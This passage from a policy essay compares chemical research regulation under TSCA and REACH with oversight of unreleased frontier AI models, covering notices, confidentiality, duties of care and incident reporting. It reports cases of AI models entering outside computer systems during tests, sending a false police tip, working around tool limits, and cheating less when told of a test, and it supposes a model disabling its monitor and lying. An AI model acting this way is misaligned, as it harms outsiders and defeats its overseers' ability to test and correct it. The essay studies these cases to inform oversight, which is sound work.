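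| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notice that a model has reached 10^25 operations, a general safety framework, and a detailed report once the model is marketed | Yes, if the notice duty covers models that the company does not plan to market |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill | Code, training data and model weights, when the government asks | No |
| June 2026 federal framework | Voluntary access up to 30 days before release | Only if the company takes part and plans a release |

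The state laws therefore fall between the TSCA research exemption and a PPORD notification. Unlike the TSCA exemption, they require regular contact with the regulator, but they don't clearly require developers to disclose that a particular internal model exists, as every PPORD notification does for a substance. Incident reports can also reveal an internal model, but only after something has gone wrong.

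### Asking about systems nobody has mentioned

The federal bill in the table would give the government the strongest power, the ability to demand a model's weights, but the least chance of using it, because the government would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper describe this as circular. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company before making it hand over information. With internal AI systems, the company holds the facts that decide whether it is covered, such as how much computation it used in training, so the regulator needs information from the company to show that it has the right to demand that information.

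Kwon and Casper call this gap information asymmetry, and it is the third of three they find in laws on frontier AI. A system used only inside its developer doesn't attract the outside scrutiny that a released product does, so a regulator may go years without using its power to request documents because nothing has prompted it to.

The argument seems too strong in one respect. Very few companies can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and they raise money, buy chips and recruit staff in public view. A federal official could list most of them without any legal power. Finding out what those companies are running this month is harder. New York's register solves only the easier problem of identifying the companies.

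Despite its delays, the PFAS reporting rule suggests how a regulator could learn about AI models it doesn't know exist. The rule required everyone who had made PFAS since 2011 to come forward, so EPA didn't have to identify them first. An AI law could similarly require every developer above a size threshold to report each model above a training threshold that its staff are using, whether or not it plans to release the model. Kwon and Casper come close to this when they say that powers to request information need to be accompanied by "affirmative disclosure obligations".

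A regulator can't tell from a company's self-reported list whether the company has left a model off. Chemical regulators face the same difficulty, but a hidden chemical still needs raw materials, storage and waste disposal, which all leave records with other parties. A hidden model leaves fewer such records, because electricity bills and chip purchases show how much computing a company does but not which models it is for. Employees are the most likely to know about a hidden model. California's law protects some of them if they speak up, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's.

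Still, a clear duty to list unreleased models would make leaving one out a violation, and someone inside the company would have to decide to commit it. At present, a developer that says nothing about such a model may be acting within the law.

### Secrets and leaks

Developers have good reasons to dislike telling the regulator. Their models and methods are trade secrets, and Kwon and Casper accept that information given to a government can reach competitors through leaks, security breaches or laws on public access to documents. If a developer is publicly traded, even the news that it has a much stronger model could move its share price.

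Chemical companies have the same worry, because the identity of a new substance may be the most valuable thing about it. REACH requires ECHA and the national authorities to always keep PPORD information confidential. Section 14 of TSCA instead lets a company claim confidentiality for trade secrets, but the company generally has to justify the claim, and most claims lapse after ten years unless renewed. Health and safety studies get much less protection. If the chemical's identity is secret, the company supplies a vaguer generic name that EPA can publish.

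The EU does something similar when a company supplies a hazardous research substance to others. The company reports the hazard to an inventory that anyone can read. According to ECHA, the public entry leaves out the company's name and can use a less specific chemical name if the company justifies it.

That last arrangement would not transfer well to AI. An anonymous chemical company is one of thousands, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. If a public register announced that an unnamed company was using a model with serious hacking ability, reporters would probably identify the company the same day. An AI register would need to be confidential, at least for entries on unreleased models, though the regulator could perhaps publish a yearly total.

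Confidentiality also depends on how many people can read a report. California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services may pass reports on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and New York's rules also allow sharing. An official who learns of a serious danger should be able to warn someone, but each new recipient makes a leak more likely.

The harm from a leak would depend mostly on what the developer had filed. A thief who stole the equivalent of a PPORD notification would learn that a model exists, roughly how large it is and how heavily the company uses it. That might help a foreign intelligence service choose a target, which is a real risk, but it would not let anyone run the model or build a copy. The federal bill would create a much greater danger because it would let the government collect the weights themselves. Secrecy is therefore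 a strong objection to handing over models and detailed methods, but a fairly weak one to filing a short notice.

Secrets are not always safer with the company than with the regulator. Kwon and Casper note that strong protection for an internal model, such as keeping it on computers cut off from the internet and vetting every supplier, is expensive and slows the company down. Competition gives companies a reason to skimp on it. A developer that objects to a notice because its secrets might leak should be able to show that it protects them well itself, and without a notice nobody has reason to ask for that evidence.

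### The agency's workload

The other practical objection is that regulators would receive more filings than they could handle, or collect them and never read them. EPA's experience with PFAS gives this some support. The agency spent years on a reporting system that was still not open, and its proposal assumed that most small importers would search their records and find nothing to report.

Much of that trouble came from asking a huge number of companies about the distant past. Notices about internal AI models would come from a few companies and cover models they are using now. Even if ten developers each had five models above the threshold, the regulator would receive 50 notices. ECHA's two-week check shows that the first reading can be clerical, provided that someone with more expertise can review any notice that seems worrying. Kwon and Casper think the expert staff and secure systems would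 be a substantial burden, but they point out that governments have set up both for banks, nuclear plants and drug companies.

The number of notices could still become unmanageable if the law defined a model too narrowly. If every weekly update counted as a new model, those 50 notices would become 2,600 a year, most of them almost identical. PPORD avoids this problem by letting one filing cover expected variations in a substance's composition and requiring a new one only when the substance is different. An AI notice could likewise cover a model and its routine updates, and the developer would file a new one when it gives the model a new kind of access or trains it much further.

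## Duties the company must carry out itself

A company that uses the TSCA research exemption tells EPA nothing, but it must review what it already knows about the substance's dangers, warn the people who handle it, put someone qualified in charge and keep records. Developers of internal AI models have loosely similar duties, some from state law and some from their own policies.

Suppose a company makes 150 kg of a new paint additive in a year. It tries out the additive in a pilot plant, a small factory for testing production methods, and sends 5 kg to another company for more tests.

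### Reviewing what the company already knows

The company starts with the health information it already has. EPA's *Exemption for research and development*, the regulation that sets these duties, lists four kinds:

- bad reactions among people exposed to the substance
- warnings from suppliers or anyone else
- data on its effects on health and the environment
- health information that came with an EPA rule or order on the substance, if the company knows of it

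The company then decides whether it has reason to believe that the additive might harm anyone's health.

The company does not have to run new tests for its review. If nobody has made the substance before, there may be almost no information on file, and the company can complete an honest review while knowing very little about it.

The company must review information in its "possession or control", which EPA's *Premanufacture Notification* (2023) defines to include the files of parent companies, subsidiaries and outside agents that help to develop or market the substance. Within the company, the review covers employees who work on the substance and are reasonably likely to have such information. The Federal Register notice adds associated companies abroad, unless local law forbids it.

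### Warnings, supervision and records

If the review reveals a possible health risk, the company must warn everyone engaged in the research, including the people who transport, store and dispose of the additive. It can label containers, post notices, write to each person or use another effective method. The wording does not need EPA approval, but the company is responsible if the warning is inadequate.

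The company that receives the 5 kg must get a written notice that the additive is for research only, along with any health warning. The research-only notice is required even if nobody knows of a hazard. Without it, the recipient might assume that EPA had reviewed the additive and use it in ordinary products.

Under EPA's definition, the technically qualified individual who uses the additive or supervises its use must also enforce safe methods and take responsibility for the safety assessments and clearances the work needs. *Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) Research and Development (R&D) Exemption*, a checklist from the law firm Wiley, explains that the person needs no professional certificate and that several people can share the role. The definition does not require independence from the project, so the scientist who most wants the experiment to go ahead can also clear it. EPA's later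 rule for microorganisms is stricter and requires a second person to approve the controls.

The company must keep records for five years of what information it reviewed, how it warned people, who received the additive and how much they got. Because the company makes more than 100 kg a year, it must also record what the additive is, how much it made and what it did with the additive. If it does not know the exact chemical identity, it can use a company code or a generic name.

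The company must prove that its work was research, but none of these records has to contain evidence of that. A company could keep every required record and still lose the exemption because it could not explain why its research needed 150 kg, so it would be sensible to keep the research plan too.

### Why laboratories can skip the review

Many laboratories do not have to review the health information, because the review is not required for research that takes place only in laboratories where staff control their exposure with "prudent laboratory practices" for substances of unknown toxicity. A laboratory here means a contained research facility that does not produce goods and uses fairly small quantities, in containers that one person can easily handle. The substance may go to another laboratory of the same kind, but the sender must still say that it is for research only.

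EPA accepts a code of laboratory standards or a safety handbook used on the premises as evidence of prudent practice. Its reasoning seems to be that a chemist who already treats every unknown substance as possibly toxic would not do much differently after reading the file.

EPA excluded pilot plants from the exception because they use relatively large quantities and their workers may operate under reduced controls. If a chemist first made 50 grams of the additive in a fume hood, the company could skip the review at that stage, but it would have to do the review once the additive reached the pilot plant.

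This distinction may be more useful for AI than the review itself, although applying it to AI is an extrapolation. Early tests of a model in a sealed environment resemble laboratory work, if staff assume the model might misbehave. Developers could reasonably begin those tests before assessing the model's risks, since the assessment depends on the results. A model that can access the company's code and that hundreds of engineers use every day is much more like a pilot plant. By EPA's reasoning, general good practice would no longer be enough, and the company would need to consider the dangers of that particular model.

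### A misreading in the AI literature

Stix and colleagues describe these duties differently in their April 2025 report for Apollo Research. They present EPA as overseeing non-commercial research on new chemicals, and they state in their summary table that an organisation must assess health risks before starting such research.

The 1986 rule applies these duties to commercial research and excludes non-commercial research, which is nearly the opposite of the first point. The report takes its definition of non-commercial research from the provision that excludes such research.

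The description of the health assessment is also too strong, because many laboratories can skip it and everyone else only has to review existing information. The word "oversight" overstates the arrangement too. Stix and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that research requires no notice to EPA, but add that it is "still regulated". That is true of commercial research, since the exemption has conditions and EPA can inspect the records, but EPA usually does not know that the research is happening.

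The error matters because the report cites these assessments as a precedent for evaluating AI models before internal deployment. The report recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities and for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. An internal team would run the tests, and a separate board, preferably of outside experts, would decide whether staff could use the model.

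TSCA's research exemption requires neither new tests nor an independent decision. The test-marketing exemption, which the report describes accurately, is a better precedent because a company has to convince EPA that its trial is safe enough. The recommendation may well be right for AI, but it would require more than chemical researchers have ever had to do, so the case for it has to come from the dangers of the models.

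### What AI developers promise before internal use

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require safety frameworks that cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Like the TSCA rule on warnings, both laws leave most of the method to the company.

The companies' frameworks already partly covered internal use before either law took effect. According to a report by Stix and colleagues, OpenAI's April 2025 framework applied to "significant agents deployed only internally". Anthropic's aimed to ensure safe use by its own employees, among others, and included a threshold for models that could do AI research autonomously. For Google DeepMind, the report cites only an early approach to models that deceive their developers about their goals. The report still recommended that companies explicitly extend their frameworks to internal deployment, test models beforehand and base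 safeguards on the results.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a later review of this kind, which Anthropic added before staff could use its Mythos Preview model more widely as an agent. The 24-hour review focused on alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended. But Anthropic acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, and that long-running tasks were hard to test in so short a time.

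Even a day of early testing can catch a model that misbehaves often, but it is much less likely to catch misbehavior that occurs once in a hundred thousand tasks or only on the third day of a long task. The developer therefore needs to keep monitoring the model after staff start using it, whereas TSCA mostly requires companies to act at the start.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on its review before internal deployment and a long appendix on monitoring internal use. Some of the monitoring checks records afterwards, and other controls block actions before they take effect. The report also assesses an internal system called Model 2. Anthropic has no plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so a law that applied only from release would not cover it.

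In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, Mowshowitz describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time. The commentary also lists a lapse that Anthropic disclosed, in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this, but the lapse shows that a written promise to monitor is not enough evidence that monitoring happens.

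Outsiders have been able to check some of the reasoning. In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's argument. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it redacted nothing. An outside reader can find a weak step in an argument this way but cannot find out whether the logs support it. An EPA inspector, by contrast, can ask for a company's records but may find that the company never wrote an argument down.

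### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Before release, the company's engineers had already used the models to help complete large software migrations, so some internal use was real work as well as testing.

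Outside evaluators also saw the model early. METR (2026) recorded its observations on 23 September, 47 days before the release. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain. METR drafted its summary, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed it off.

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low. Part of the evidence came from tests in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

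Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic's "low" rating but disputes its judgement that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research. Anthropic made that judgement a few days after METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9. Whoever is right, Anthropic writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it. A chemical company has similar freedom when it decides, based on its own file, whether it has "reason to believe" in a risk.

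A more basic problem is that the model often seems to detect when it is being tested. Anthropic examined transcripts from its automated behaviour tests with tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test in a way that affected a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic said very little about the effect. The 43% figure does not show whether the model behaved better or worse, or by how much.

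A small experiment suggests that a model's behaviour can change a lot when it believes it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also told the model about the test, which is different from letting the model guess.

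Some arithmetic shows why this weakens the evidence. Let *p* be the share of tests that the model recognises, *a* its rate of bad behaviour in those tests, and *u* its rate when it suspects nothing. A tester who cannot tell the two kinds of test apart will measure:

measured rate = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *u*

In the extreme case where the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, *a* is zero, so the sandbox result of 3.1% means that *u* is 3.1% divided by (1 − *p*).

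| Share of tests the model recognises | Rate when it suspects nothing |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 31% |

These are illustrations, not estimates of what Mythos 5.2 does. The 43% comes from different tests and counts only cases in which suspicion shaped a choice. The table shows that a low measured rate is fairly reassuring if the model recognises half of its tests, but much less so if it recognises nearly all of them. Opus 5.5 did about as well in the sandbox with a lower test-awareness score, which is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that suspicion may not explain the whole improvement since Mythos 5.

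A model that suspects it is in a simulation may also behave worse, doing things it would avoid if it thought real people were involved. Its tests would then overstate the danger of ordinary use, but the tests themselves would be dangerous if the simulation turned out to be connected to something real.

A technically qualified individual can learn about a substance from a good experiment because its toxicity doesn't depend on whether anyone is measuring it. Someone in the same position at an AI company would also have to judge how far to trust the experiment, because an AI system may behave differently when it is tested. They would need records of ordinary internal use to compare with the tests.

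### People who never agreed to take part

TSCA's research duties mainly protect the people doing the research. A worker who reads a warning on a drum can put on gloves, ask for better ventilation or object. The rule depends on the person who needs the warning being close to the substance, and on the company knowing who that person is.

An internal AI model may harm somebody in another country without putting the engineer who uses it in any danger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems without authorisation. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

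Something similar happened when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's generally released models. These incidents show that work on a model can have consequences for outsiders who never agreed to take part. All of them happened during tests rather than everyday internal use, so they do not show how often ordinary use causes harm.

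These people could not have been warned as TSCA requires, because nobody knew beforehand whose systems the models would enter. Anthropic notified the affected organisations in its four cases only after it had found the incidents. It did not identify one incident from January 2026 until August.

The evidence of that incident was in Anthropic's transcripts. The company's first search covered about 141,000 of them and missed the relevant set. After finding the fourth case, it widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found no other cases as serious. TSCA's duty to review information in a company's possession works for files that a few employees can read. An AI developer may possess evidence of harm for months without anyone seeing it, so a similar duty would need to specify how often the company searches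 its logs and what it looks for.

The contrast with chemicals is only partial, because a leak from a pilot plant can harm the neighbours, and the research exemption does not require the company to warn them either. But waste-disposal laws still apply, and they protect people outside the site, which is part of the reason the exemption can focus on workers.

For AI, warning staff would still be useful, because an engineer who knows that a model tends to work around restrictions may read its requests more carefully. But the warning would protect outsiders only if the engineer acted on it. Anthropic argues in its August report that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is more likely to come from internal use than from external use. If that is right, the person in charge of an internal model needs the authority to cut off its access or stop its work, since the people it might harm cannot protect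 themselves.

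## Reporting harm found during research

The TSCA research exemption frees a company from filing a premanufacture notice, but section 8(e) of TSCA still requires it to report evidence that a substance is dangerous. The 1986 Federal Register notice makes clear that this duty covers research substances.

### What section 8(e) requires

The duty applies to companies that make, process or distribute a chemical. If one of them obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, it must tell EPA, unless it knows that EPA already has the information. Contract laboratories and consultants have no such duty, according to EPA's question-and-answer document *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*. Their clients must report what the laboratories and consultants find.

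EPA considers a risk substantial if it is of considerable concern, given how serious and how likely the effect is. The company can't offset the risk against the chemical's economic benefits. It has 30 calendar days to report the risk, but it must telephone as soon as it knows of an emergency, such as a serious spill.

The company in the previous section might test its paint additive on rats. If the treated rats develop significantly more benign tumours than the untreated ones, the company should report this without waiting to see whether the tumours turn malignant. It also shouldn't withhold the result because it doubts that rats are a good guide to people. For the most serious effects, such as cancer and birth defects, EPA expects a report even without evidence that anyone has been exposed. EPA reasons that a chemical in commerce will reach somebody, but this is less convincing for a substance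 that has never left a laboratory.

Almost anything is poisonous in a large enough dose, so EPA also gives companies a rough scale for deciding what to report. Toxicologists measure how poisonous a substance is by the dose that kills half the test animals. If that dose, when swallowed, is below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the company should report the result. Between 50 and 500 milligrams, whether it should report depends on how much contact people have with the substance. Above 500, the company generally needn't report.

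Section 8(e) doesn't require a company to run tests or to search for information it doesn't have. EPA counts as "known" whatever a prudent person in the same position would know, so a company can't avoid reporting by carelessly or deliberately ignoring its own files. But if the company never tests the additive on rats, it has no result to report, so it may have the least to report about its least-studied substances.

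### DuPont and PFOA

The best-known violation involved PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid), a PFAS that DuPont used to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. PFOA was an established commercial chemical, so the case is evidence about the reporting duty, not the research exemption.

EPA filed two complaints in 2004 alleging that DuPont had withheld information since 1981. In 1981, according to the agency, the company found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers and learned that at least one of them had passed it to her fetus. By the mid-1980s it had also found PFOA in public drinking water near the plant. Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration*, a legal commentary, says the company also did not report studies of possible birth defects.

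At the time, companies had 15 days to report a substantial risk. EPA filed its first complaint 23 years after the earliest of these findings. The press release *EPA Fines Teflon Maker DuPont for Chemical Cover-Up* (CSRwire, 2005) credits a petition from the Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, with alerting the agency.

DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting liability. It agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. According to EPA (2005), the penalty was the largest it had ever obtained administratively under any environmental law. WaterWorld's *DuPont to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA case over Teflon chemical* reports that seven of the eight counts concerned section 8(e). Four of the eight relied on information that EPA obtained only after it began the case.

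The case shows why EPA may not notice when a company hides a bad result, since a company with no bad results also sends it nothing. A single case can't show how often companies withhold information.

### The 1991 audit programme

EPA got a broader view of compliance in 1991 through a one-time Compliance Audit Program, which invited companies to search their files for overdue reports. Companies had told the agency that its very high penalties discouraged them from auditing old studies, because an audit might reveal years of violations. EPA (1991) maintained that its interpretation of section 8(e) had always been sound, but it created the program to get the missing data.

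A company that joined agreed to audit its files, submit any overdue studies and pay a fixed penalty for each one. The penalty was $15,000 for a study of effects in people and $6,000 for any other study, up to a total of $1 million. A company with only animal studies would reach the maximum at its 167th study and pay nothing for the rest.

In April, EPA (1991) changed the timetable to encourage companies to send in studies as they found them. A company with many records could ask for more time, but EPA would look unfavourably on the request if the company had submitted nothing by 29 November.

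The programme led to settlements with 123 companies by 1996, according to an EPA statement reproduced on omb.report. Published accounts usually put the number of overdue studies at more than 10,000, an average of over 80 per company. Section 8(e) had been in force since 1977, so these companies had built up the backlog during about 14 years of ordinary enforcement. This makes it doubtful that companies generally reported what they should have.

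But the number probably overstates how much dangerous information companies had withheld. Once a company had joined, it had good reason to submit even studies that might not have been reportable. Submitting one cost at most $6,000 if it involved only animals, and leaving it out could have led to a much larger penalty later. Some studies were also overdue because the rule was unclear and companies had honestly disagreed with EPA about which results were reportable, especially results on lethal doses. *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003) later revised EPA's advice and extended the deadline to 30 days.

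The programme also covered only companies that volunteered. Those that stayed out may have had nothing to report, or they may have had more to report and chosen not to disclose it. The total doesn't separate research substances from products on sale. EPA still lacked DuPont's 1981 findings when the programme ended, so even reduced penalties did not get everything reported. The programme is good evidence that companies under-reported on a large scale when nobody checked, but it can't provide a reliable rate of under-reporting.

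### What AI laws count as an incident

Frontier developers must also report some kinds of harm after it occurs, and these duties can apply to unreleased models. The duties differ from section 8(e) mainly in what triggers a report.

| Law or code | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with or theft of its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
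| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious security breaches, including theft of weights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only the provision on deception doesn't require actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, but excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it.

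The EU Code treats a serious security breach as an incident even if nobody is hurt, and gives the developer five days to report it. Kwon and Casper note that the Code's reporting duty applies throughout a model's life, including before release, but this helps with internal models only if the AI Act covers them.

A developer covered by all three regimes may have to report the same event three times. EPA avoids some duplicate reporting by accepting certain reports that a company has already made to another authority. For example, a company that has properly reported a chemical spill to the National Response Center, the federal emergency line, doesn't have to report it again under section 8(e).

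### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website contained no description of the killer.

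The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic published the case two days later, along with others, in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report describes four kinds of behaviour:

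- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages

Anthropic said these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins to other organisations' computers it had disclosed earlier. Some involved the websites of US federal, state and local agencies. The company notified each agency and briefed the White House.

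None of the three AI regimes would clearly have required a report of the false tip. The tip seems to fall outside SB 53 because nobody was injured and the model misled the police rather than its developer. A small model such as Haiku 4.5 may also fall below the law's training-compute threshold. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and its definition is similar, so the result would probably have been the same. The EU Code requires reports only of serious harm or a serious breach, and a tip that landed in a spam folder was neither. If the police in an EU country had arrested an innocent person because of such a tip, the Code's provision on fundamental rights might have applied.

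The link-shortening cases come closer to California's definition, because Claude was getting around a limit its own developer had set. But Anthropic would have had to report them only if the method was deceptive and showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The company makes that judgement first, and it could reasonably decide that a shortened link is far from meeting those conditions.

The case is an imperfect example of internal deployment, because customers could already use Haiku 4.5. But the model was working on a task that Anthropic had set for its own purposes, and the police had no way to know that an AI system was responsible until the company chose to tell them.

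### When the deadline starts

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery does little about slow detection. If Anthropic had found the false tip on 1 October, it would have told the police within six days and met a 15-day limit, even though almost 12 weeks had passed since the model sent the tip. Anthropic did not find the January break-in until August, and a shorter deadline would not have changed that.

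Section 8(e) also depends on what a company knows, but its "prudent person" standard includes what the company could reasonably be expected to know. An AI rule could make that standard concrete by requiring developers to regularly search the logs most likely to show serious harm, such as those of systems with internet access.

Heavy penalties for late reports could make the problem worse, as chemical companies told EPA before the audit programme. Anthropic searched a vast number of old transcripts, and if each late discovery had carried a large fine, it would have had a reason to search fewer. EPA's fixed penalties are one way to encourage such searches, but the discount they offer should be temporary, or companies will learn to wait for the next one.

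The federal government has begun to demand faster reports but has not yet passed a law requiring them. In October, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the incident prompted a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to tell AI companies to report and immediately correct rogue behaviour by their products. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of its leaders is to build a reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. Until that system has a definition of "rogue behaviour" and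 a deadline, a company has to guess whether a false tip marked as spam qualifies and how soon to report it.

### Worrying results that hurt nobody

A company that finds a danger in a rat study has to report it before any person has fallen ill. AI incident rules mostly require a report after somebody has been harmed, so they can miss dangers that a developer finds in testing.

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model in a closed environment. In 12 of 200 runs, the model switches off the software that monitors it and then lies about it. If the test was designed to provoke deception, SB 53 does not treat the result as an incident. The EU Code would not either, because nothing serious has happened outside the test. California might not hear of the result until the developer's next quarterly summary, perhaps nearly three months later. Under a rule like section 8(e), the developer would have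 to report the result within 30 days if it reasonably supported the conclusion that the model presented a substantial risk.

There are good reasons to exclude tests from incident rules. Testers try hard to make models misbehave, so they would generate reports constantly, and the regulator would learn little from most of them. Developers might also design gentler tests if they had to report every alarming result.

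EPA has dealt with a similar difficulty, since toxicologists deliberately increase doses until animals are harmed. Its scale for lethal doses filters out many unremarkable results, and it asks companies to consider reporting a routine test when harm appears at lower doses than previously reported. An AI developer could similarly consider how much pressure the testers had to apply. If a model disabled its monitoring only after testers told it to pursue a goal at any cost, the result would be like harm at a very high dose. Disabling it while fixing an ordinary bug would be much more worrying. AI testers have no agreed unit of pressure comparable to milligrams per kilogram, so the first thresholds would be partly arbitrary and the regulator would need to revise them.

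Under that approach, a developer would probably not have to report the false tip on its own, because it was minor and did no damage. A pattern of such behaviour might have to be reported. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviours in its October report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. A regulator would want to know if the same tendency appeared in a more capable model with access to the company's training systems, even if the only examples so far involved web forms and shortened links.

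A reporting duty is also less likely to discourage testing by frontier developers than by chemical companies. A chemical company can choose not to test a research substance, but large frontier developers have to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, so they can't easily avoid learning about that risk. They could still choose easy tests, so a regulator would have to examine how they tested as well as what they reported.

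### Employees who know

Outsiders can't see a test inside a closed environment, so if a company keeps quiet about a bad result, only its staff or contractors can reveal it. EPA's policy on section 8(e) takes this into account by expecting companies to have an internal procedure for informing employees what to report, how to report it and what penalties apply if the company fails to tell EPA. According to EPA, the company must also tell an employee who reports a problem whether it passed the report on. If it did not, it must inform the employee of their protected right to go directly to the agency.

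SB 53 gives some AI employees comparable protection. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and update the person who made the report on the investigation every month.

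This protection covers more situations than the incident rule, because an employee can report a danger before anyone is injured. Someone who believed that the 12 deceptive runs pointed to a catastrophic danger could report them even if the developer had no duty to do so. But SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across the same logs would have to rely on California's general labour law, and so might an outside contractor, if that law covered them.

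The RAISE Act has no such provision, but New York's general labour law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In either state, an employee may still hesitate to report a test result that perhaps only five or six people have seen, because the company may be able to guess who reported it even if the report is anonymous.

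## When research turns into ordinary use, or the system changes

Suppose the company with the paint additive finishes its tests with 40 kg left over. The additive works, and a customer wants to buy it. The company can't sell the 40 kg yet, because the exemption covers only research and EPA has never reviewed the additive for anything else.

### Leftover stock

If the company plans to make more of the additive for sale, it must file a premanufacture notice or, if it qualifies, a notice under a narrower exemption such as the low-volume one. After the review, it may sell the old stock along with the new. When EPA wrote this rule in 1986, a company could go ahead once the review period ended, unless EPA acted to stop it. Since Congress amended TSCA in 2016, EPA has had to reach one of five conclusions about the risk and take any action that conclusion requires.

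Some companies only want to use up what they have, without making more. According to the Federal Register notice, several of them asked for a quicker review of one-time uses. EPA refused because it would have had to find that such uses "will not present an unreasonable risk", and it could not make that finding for leftover chemicals in general. The company therefore has to file the same kind of notice for its 40 kg of additive as it would for a new product line. The additive also stays off the TSCA Inventory because the company never manufactures it for ordinary commercial use. A second company that wanted to make it would have to file its own notice.

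When an experiment ends, the whole AI model remains, and an engineer can put it into ordinary use by changing a permission. There is no surplus to weigh or lock away, as there can be with a chemical.

### What can leave without a review

The 1986 rule allows some traces and uses of a research substance in commerce without a notice. One exception covers impurities, such as the traces of catalyst described earlier. If the chemical containing them is itself new, the company must file a notice for that chemical, but not for the catalyst.

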